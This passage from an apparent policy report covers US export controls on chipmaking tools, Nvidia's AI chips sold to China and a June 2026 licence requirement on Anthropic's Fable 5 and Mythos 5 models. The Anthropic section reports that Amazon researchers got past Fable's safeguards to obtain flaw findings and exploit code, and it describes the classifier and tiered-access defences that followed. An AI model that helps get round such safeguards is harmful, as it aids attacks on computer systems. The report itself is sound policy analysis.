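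The EUV ban cost one large company, ASML, a great deal of money, so on Olson's theory it should have been vulnerable. But the ban had organised support from American security officials and later from American toolmakers, who complained that their foreign rivals faced looser rules. ASML was also lobbying a government that did not answer to Dutch voters. The case doesn't refute Olson, but it shows that a single company with billions at stake can fail to overturn a restriction for seven years.

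### China's own machines

Critics argue that such limits give China a reason to build what it can't buy. In July 2026 a Reuters report in The Straits Times identified a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines, which use water beneath the lens. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with deliveries to leading Chinese chipmakers. It was founded in August 2023, the month before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, and has registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion).

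A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had not expected China to make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five machines don't disprove the forecast. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), and a source told Reuters that the Chinese model still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. But even a poor machine gives a chipmaker an alternative if ASML's engineers leave.

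EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype machine, but it had not yet made working chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source and said 90% of its components were Chinese. ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production of the light source three to five years away. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable complete machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements may be intended partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Chinese researchers also need to show results to keep their state funding, so the claims and their timing deserve some caution.

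The restrictions have probably increased China's spending on lithography and made its chipmakers more willing to try domestic machines, but they don't determine how fast China's lithography work succeeds. Chinese companies are already close to the frontier in the tools that etch wafers and deposit thin layers on them. They remain furthest behind in EUV, which the Dutch have withheld since 2019.

Limits on servicing chipmaking machines could be a harder test of whether restrictions hold. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending service could make the machines used to produce Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in China are local, and the chip factories could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace, although a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply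 some of the lasers. Requiring permission for each service visit would let Washington adjust the pressure, but it would also alert Chinese factories, which could stock up on parts and train their own staff before officials refused permission.

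## AI chips: sales to China from 2022 to 2026

The limits on chipmaking machines make it hard for China to produce advanced chips. Another set of American rules limits the finished chips it can buy. These rules affect Nvidia more than any other company. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. It twice redesigned its products to stay within the limits, and in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed them after the company lobbied it. A year later Nvidia was forecasting no revenue from AI chips in China, and Congress was close to passing tighter limits.

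### Processing power and chip-to-chip speed

Training a large AI model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule therefore set thresholds for both processing power and link speed. A chip needed an export licence for China if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

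The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip at the time, could do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials had evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100.

Because the restrictions covered only chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without slowing the processor. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, which had about three times the A100's processing power, and sold the result as the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had organised the calculations to reduce delays from the slower links.

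In October 2023 the department stopped counting link speed, so any chip with a score of at least 4,800 needed a licence. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. The rule also covered some weaker chips, because a buyer could make up for their lower performance by using more of them. For these chips, the department considered both the score and the performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lower thresholds were a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

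Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its score was just over 1% below the threshold in the first combination, and its density was about 9% below the threshold in the second.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from 2022 |
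| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from 2026 |

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power, so it was a poor chip for training. But its memory was faster, and neither rule had limited memory speed. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its score suggested.

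Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would restrict exports of the new chip the next day, but the government did not restrict exports of the H20 until 16 months later.

### The H20 and the government's share

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year to January 2026. H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, The Standard reported in *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall*.

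The government changed its mind within three months. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it of licences, and Representative John Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object. Nvidia's lobbying probably contributed, but the administration was also negotiating with China over trade and rare-earth supplies. S&P Global noted that the Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions on chip-design software for China on 2 July, less than two weeks before Nvidia's announcement. Nvidia doesn't sell that software, so both decisions look like part of a wider bargain with Beijing.

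In August the administration said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of the proceeds from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors at the end of the month that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment. The arrangement gave the Treasury a direct financial interest in sales that the government had stopped on security grounds four months earlier.

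Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s sold under the licences, just over 1% of the charge it had taken in the spring. Chinese officials had become the main obstacle to sales. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking technology. Officials then urged Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

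### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much larger concession, because the H200's processing score is 6.7 times the H20's and its memory is faster than the H100's. Under a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026, exporters still needed a licence, but officials would consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. The change applied to chips with processing scores below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second.

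The government replaced its share of the proceeds with a 25% tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff applies because the licence requires Nvidia to send its chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, to the United States for inspection before they go to China.

In late January WIRED declared in a headline that Nvidia's campaign to sell to China had finally paid off, according to CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026). In February the government licensed small quantities for specific customers. But later that month Nvidia reported that it had earned nothing from the licence and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Faisal.

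### What Nvidia earned in China

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from the same annual report, counts sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. The last row of the table below uses Faisal's figure for the most recent quarter, which may follow a different method.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue | Position on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | A800 and H800 sold freely until October 2023 |
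| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | H20 sold freely |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | H20 sold freely until April 2025 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% | Less advanced chips only |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year after the US government tightened its export rule in October 2023, because the company sold chips designed to comply with the restrictions. Revenue dropped substantially only after April 2025, when the government restricted the compliant chip too.

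These figures overstate how much Nvidia sold inside China. In the year to January 2026, it sold about $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement stopped it. That leaves roughly $15 billion of that year's Chinese revenue unexplained. Gaming chips probably account for some of it, but Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue was only $16 billion. Nvidia warns that the final user may not be in the country where the customer has its headquarters. For example, a Chinese computer maker can sell its servers abroad, and a Chinese internet company can install chips in a data centre in Malaysia.

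Nvidia also grew so quickly elsewhere that it could do without the Chinese market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### How much Nvidia spent on lobbying

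Nvidia did little lobbying in Washington before 2025. It paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024 but spent nearly $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months To Lobby*. By then, the outgoing Biden administration had issued rules limiting chip sales to much of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before they took effect. Nvidia spent $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, Legis1 reported.

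Estimates of the campaign's total cost differ. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. Teter sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, and helped direct its lobbying. CBS's sources said he spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

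Public filings support a smaller figure. Nvidia's own team reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, and Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the source of $3.7 million of the CBS total. The $4.97 million covered lobbying on antitrust, energy for data centres and AI regulation as well as China.

Either sum is tiny compared with the sales at stake. In August 2025, Huang estimated that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products. If half of that were profit, a $5 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of a year's access to the market by 0.02 percentage points. Olson's theory would predict such a campaign, since Nvidia could expect most of the gain.

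Lobbying reports leave out other ways of gaining influence. Huang confirmed to senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) points out that the donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Trump also owns millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. The timing has drawn suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the donation affected the decision.

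### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Some buyers got Nvidia's best chips without a licence. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, of diverting them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of the government's investigation into Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). On a later site visit, Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation.

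Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing calls baseless. Huang admits the affair but says he gave her no confidential information and does not believe she is a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, as AI-related shares were falling and Trump was pressing for his return. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. The administration's worry about the stock market gave it its own reason to support the company.

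At the hearing, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", which he had long denied. He still said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he expressed "great confidence" in Nvidia's customers. Nvidia mostly sells to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Chips can therefore change hands several times after they leave Nvidia, and can be smuggled even if Nvidia's own customers are trustworthy. CoCom had the same difficulty following goods once they left the factory.

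Nvidia responded by tightening its own controls. Jensen Huang told the committee that the company had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that many of its cloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

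Chinese companies can also use advanced chips by renting time on them in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An export licence covers the shipment of a chip, so using one remotely from China may not require a licence. After the allegations about Huang became public, Chinese AI companies tried to rent more computing power abroad because they feared that Washington would close this route, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

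### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. AI programmers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, their spending pays for American research, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, finds it harder to attract those developers. If they switch, the open models they release may run best on Huawei's chips, giving customers in other countries a reason to buy them. Nvidia's annual report describes this as a commercial risk, since open models built for a competitor's chips could reduce demand for Nvidia's.

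Supporters of the controls reply that the chips would help China's armed forces and its AI companies. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had spent years raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Evidence of this help is easier to find for AI companies than for the military. DeepSeek built a leading model with chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. A military user could rent the same kind of chip from a Chinese cloud company, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

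The dependence argument assumes that Chinese buyers would choose Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. But the limits on chipmaking machines restrict how many advanced chips Huawei can have made. As long as Chinese demand exceeds that supply, Huawei can sell every chip it gets, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

Beijing has also been unwilling to let its companies become dependent on American chips. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had approved them, and Nvidia couldn't tell whether Beijing would allow imports of the H200. American officials can't create dependence just by permitting sales. They would also find dependence hard to use as leverage, because the threat to cut off supplies gives China a reason to develop its own chips.

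China's reluctance also limited how much the 2025 concessions harmed security, because chips that never arrived could not help its army. But Chinese companies' demand for computing power abroad suggests that many of them still want Nvidia's best products, regardless of what their government says about the weaker ones.

### The 2027 defence bill

In December 2025 Nvidia still had enough support to keep the GAIN AI Act, a bill limiting its sales, out of the annual defence act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". According to Tom's Hardware, China's import bans had made the win much less valuable, and Nvidia's critics were already preparing another bill.

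They had more success in July 2026, when Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill for 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers were also adding two other China measures to the bill, and Beijing protested that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

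The November scandal won over uncommitted lawmakers. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December. His was the last approval the measures needed to be included in the final defense bill.

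Faisal describes what the package would do:

| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restricts remote use of chips in foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
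| MATCH Act | Presses allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment |

Blackwell is the generation after the H200. The administration had not allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly prevent the president from allowing them in a future trade deal. The H200 would remain eligible for licences, subject to the 30-day review. Congress would rarely succeed in blocking a licence if it had to pass a resolution that the president could veto, as it does with arms sales. The package would therefore leave Nvidia with much of what it gained in January 2026.

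Tracking could reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to China, but not what anyone was using it for. American inspectors had the same problem with exported supercomputers in the 1990s.

On 4 December congressional leaders were preparing to publish the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A president who disliked chip measures in the bill would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. Trump vetoed the bill for 2021 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

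### Why Nvidia lost ground

Nvidia's successes depended on a few people in the executive branch. It won licences for particular chips, as Olson's theory suggests a single large company would, but the 2023 thresholds stayed in place. A licence is easier to obtain than a change in the law, but the next official can refuse it. The White House supported Nvidia in both 2025 and 2026, but by 2026 that support could no longer keep new limits out of the defence bill.

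The scandal made it politically riskier for lawmakers to side with Nvidia, but it can't explain the whole change, because the AI Overwatch Act entered the Senate bill four months before Huang resigned. The allegations about Loral and Hughes had made it similarly risky to side with satellite makers in 1998, when Congress also used the defence bill to limit a president who favoured exports. The officials who had approved the chip sales also came under scrutiny. On 3 December the Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear at a hearing two weeks later.

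The commercial argument had weakened by then. Nvidia had gained little from its licences, and its revenue was doubling without China. Lawmakers could vote for the package without believing it would seriously harm Nvidia or the American chip industry.

The ban on Blackwell sales could expire in mid-2028 if the bill becomes law in December 2026. Nvidia is already shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, and plans a new generation every year. By 2028 it will be able to argue, as the computer makers did in the 1990s, that the government is restricting an old product.

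## AI models: the licence requirement on Anthropic that lasted 18 days

The chip rules limit the hardware that Chinese companies can use to train and run AI models. The US government has also tried twice to restrict the models themselves. It abandoned the first attempt in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The second, in June 2026, took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. The government withdrew it 18 days later.

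### The January 2025 rule on model weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added the weights of the most capable closed models to the Commerce Department's control list, in the same rule that limited chip sales to much of the world. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt.

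In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

Most foreign customers would not have noticed the rule even if it had survived. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep their weights on servers they control, and customers send requests and get answers over the internet. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights therefore doesn't reach ordinary users.

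### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them. The order made this voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had extra safeguards to stop the public from using it that way. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

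Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set off the government's response. Bessent was leading the administration's work on Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks.

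The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor, already known and could be found by other public models. It later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws.

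Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

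On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations listed in an attachment to a second letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

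### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick relied on two legal powers for the Anthropic letter. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

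Both powers apply to exports and similar transfers, and the department had long held that using software over the internet was neither. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions saying this, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website. The House of Representatives apparently agreed, since in January 2026 it had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. The bill had not become law.

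The government could have argued that remote use of a model gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign company can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing because the existing rules exempt a very similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

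Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position was at least plausible. An individual answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled know-how, as an engineer's advice might. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every foreigner's use of the model, including help with a spreadsheet, the government would have needed to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from the rest. The military-intelligence power was also an odd basis for a worldwide rule, since it concerns a short list of countries and the letter applied the same restriction to Canadians and Russians.

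Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm with Canadian employees, had been using Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model hosted online, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on whether the order was legal, just as no final ruling ever settled whether the old encryption controls were constitutional.

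### Why the government withdrew the requirement

The best-documented reason for lifting the requirement is that Anthropic made commitments in return. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised selected agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious ways around the safeguards. Asked in September whether the administration trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lutnick said it trusted the company because "They've done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

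Not all of the commitments were new. Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, and the tests of Fable before its launch had not prevented the dispute. The promise to continue and expand the testing gave officials something to announce, but its security value is hard to judge because the full terms are secret.

Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good,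 the new classifier may have mattered more as a visible response to the complaint than as protection. It also can't be the reason Mythos 5 returned, because that model has fewer safeguards and depends on careful selection of its users.

There is less evidence that legal weakness forced the government to withdraw the requirement. Legion sued only a week before the withdrawal, and no judge had acted. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had skipped a required consultation (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Officials may well have wanted to avoid answering those questions in court. But Lutnick conceded nothing about his authority and reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

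Commercial pressure was heavy. Anthropic said the order had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls, and the number of signatories later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Other AI companies also had reason to worry, because someone might find a similar bypass in any of their models.

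Evidence that this pressure changed officials' minds is mostly indirect. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign rivals, but that no official had confirmed this. The government also restored Mythos 5 to organisations that protect critical infrastructure before it restored the mass-market product, which doesn't fit a purely commercial explanation. The cybersecurity experts were making a security argument too, since the shutdown had taken a useful tool away from defenders.

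Anthropic was under commercial pressure to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would have been a concern during the sale. The company's losses therefore gave it a reason to lobby and gave the government leverage. Both sides wanted a quick agreement, and they reached a deal that restored Anthropic's market and gave the government more access to future models.

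Politics complicates this account. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Lutnick addressed the letter ending the order to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown rather than to Amodei, who had clashed with the administration. Personal hostility may have made the order harsher, and Brown's diplomacy may have shortened it. But the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month, so its concern about hacking was not simply a pretext for punishing Anthropic.

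### What outlived the licence requirement

OpenAI had shown its new GPT-5.6 models to the government before launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners (roughly 20, according to Quartz, 2026) whose names it had shared with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", but said accepting it was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

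CAISI then tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). This was legally true because the executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI received the request while Anthropic's public model was still offline, and could see what might happen if it refused. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, argues in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the threat of another letter makes the voluntary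 system coercive in practice.

The government therefore gave up the licence requirement but kept much of the influence it had gained. Early access lets officials find a problem before a model has customers, when delay harms the developer less and few users will complain. The arrangement is fragile because it depends on private promises and on officials' willingness to repeat the threat, and Lutnick's letter set no criteria for repeating it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States still has no trusted standard process for evaluating these models and no proportionate remedy when it finds a fault.

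### One model, sold in two versions

Fable and Mythos are an example of tiered access, in which a company sells a safeguarded version of a product to everyone and the full version only to approved users. The arrangement continued after the June dispute. From 1 July anyone could use Fable 5 again, while only approved organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was working with the government to offer Mythos to more of its partners in the United States and abroad.

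The reason for having two versions is that the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. A bank may hire a security firm to break into its systems and report the weak points, and the firm's questions to a model will look much like a criminal's. After the June dispute, Anthropic published the rules that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to follow:

| Type of request | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
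|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Blocks it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Blocks it until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

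When Fable 5 blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead. Most customers could therefore keep working, which made the restriction easier for the market to accept than a ban.

Fable, the public version, uses the same underlying model as Mythos, and only safeguards keep the dangerous abilities out of its customers' reach, so a fault in Fable alarmed officials about both. GPS also had civilian and military versions, but civilian receivers did not contain the military key.

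Anthropic has also proposed a 0-to-4 scale for judging how serious such faults are, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A method of getting around the safeguards scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what widely available tools already provide. Like the foreign-availability test in export law, this rule restricts less as rival products improve. A fault that would once have been serious stops counting, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. There is a good argument for this, because blocking help that an attacker can get elsewhere protects very little. It also suits the companies, which could loosen their safeguards as their competitors catch up.

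### The comparison with encryption

William Reinsch, who ran American export controls during the encryption dispute, sees the Anthropic case as a repeat of earlier ones. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict American controls on encryption, supercomputers, night-vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged customers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop substitutes. He also doubts that any technical safeguard will work permanently. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more firmly that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

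Reinsch thinks technology leaks matter more now than they did when the United States had no close rival, and that neither strict nor loose controls work well. He does not conclude that governments should stop restricting the technology.

The main reply to the encryption comparison is that a hosted model, like the GPS signal, can be switched off. Once PGP was on foreign computers, no American official could remove it, and anyone with a copy could make another. Anthropic's customers never had a copy of Fable, so when the company stopped answering requests on 12 June, the model became unavailable everywhere at once, including in products that other businesses had built on it.

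The switch works only on models that an American company hosts. It can't recall stolen or published weights, and customers who lose an American model can turn to a Chinese open-weight one. In June it also couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, or attackers from defenders. Anthropic could fix part of that by verifying its users' identities in advance, which would make a future order limited to foreigners easier to carry out and less disruptive in the United States.

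Foreign customers noticed how quickly Washington could cut them off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said it showed that the European Union needed its own AI. European governments had drawn the same lesson from American control of GPS before they built Galileo.

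## Companies on both sides: divisions within industry over restrictions

The June 2026 order against Anthropic began with a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. Companies often disagree about restrictions because a rule that costs a seller money may protect its rival, secure supplies for its customers or suit a firm that already complies.

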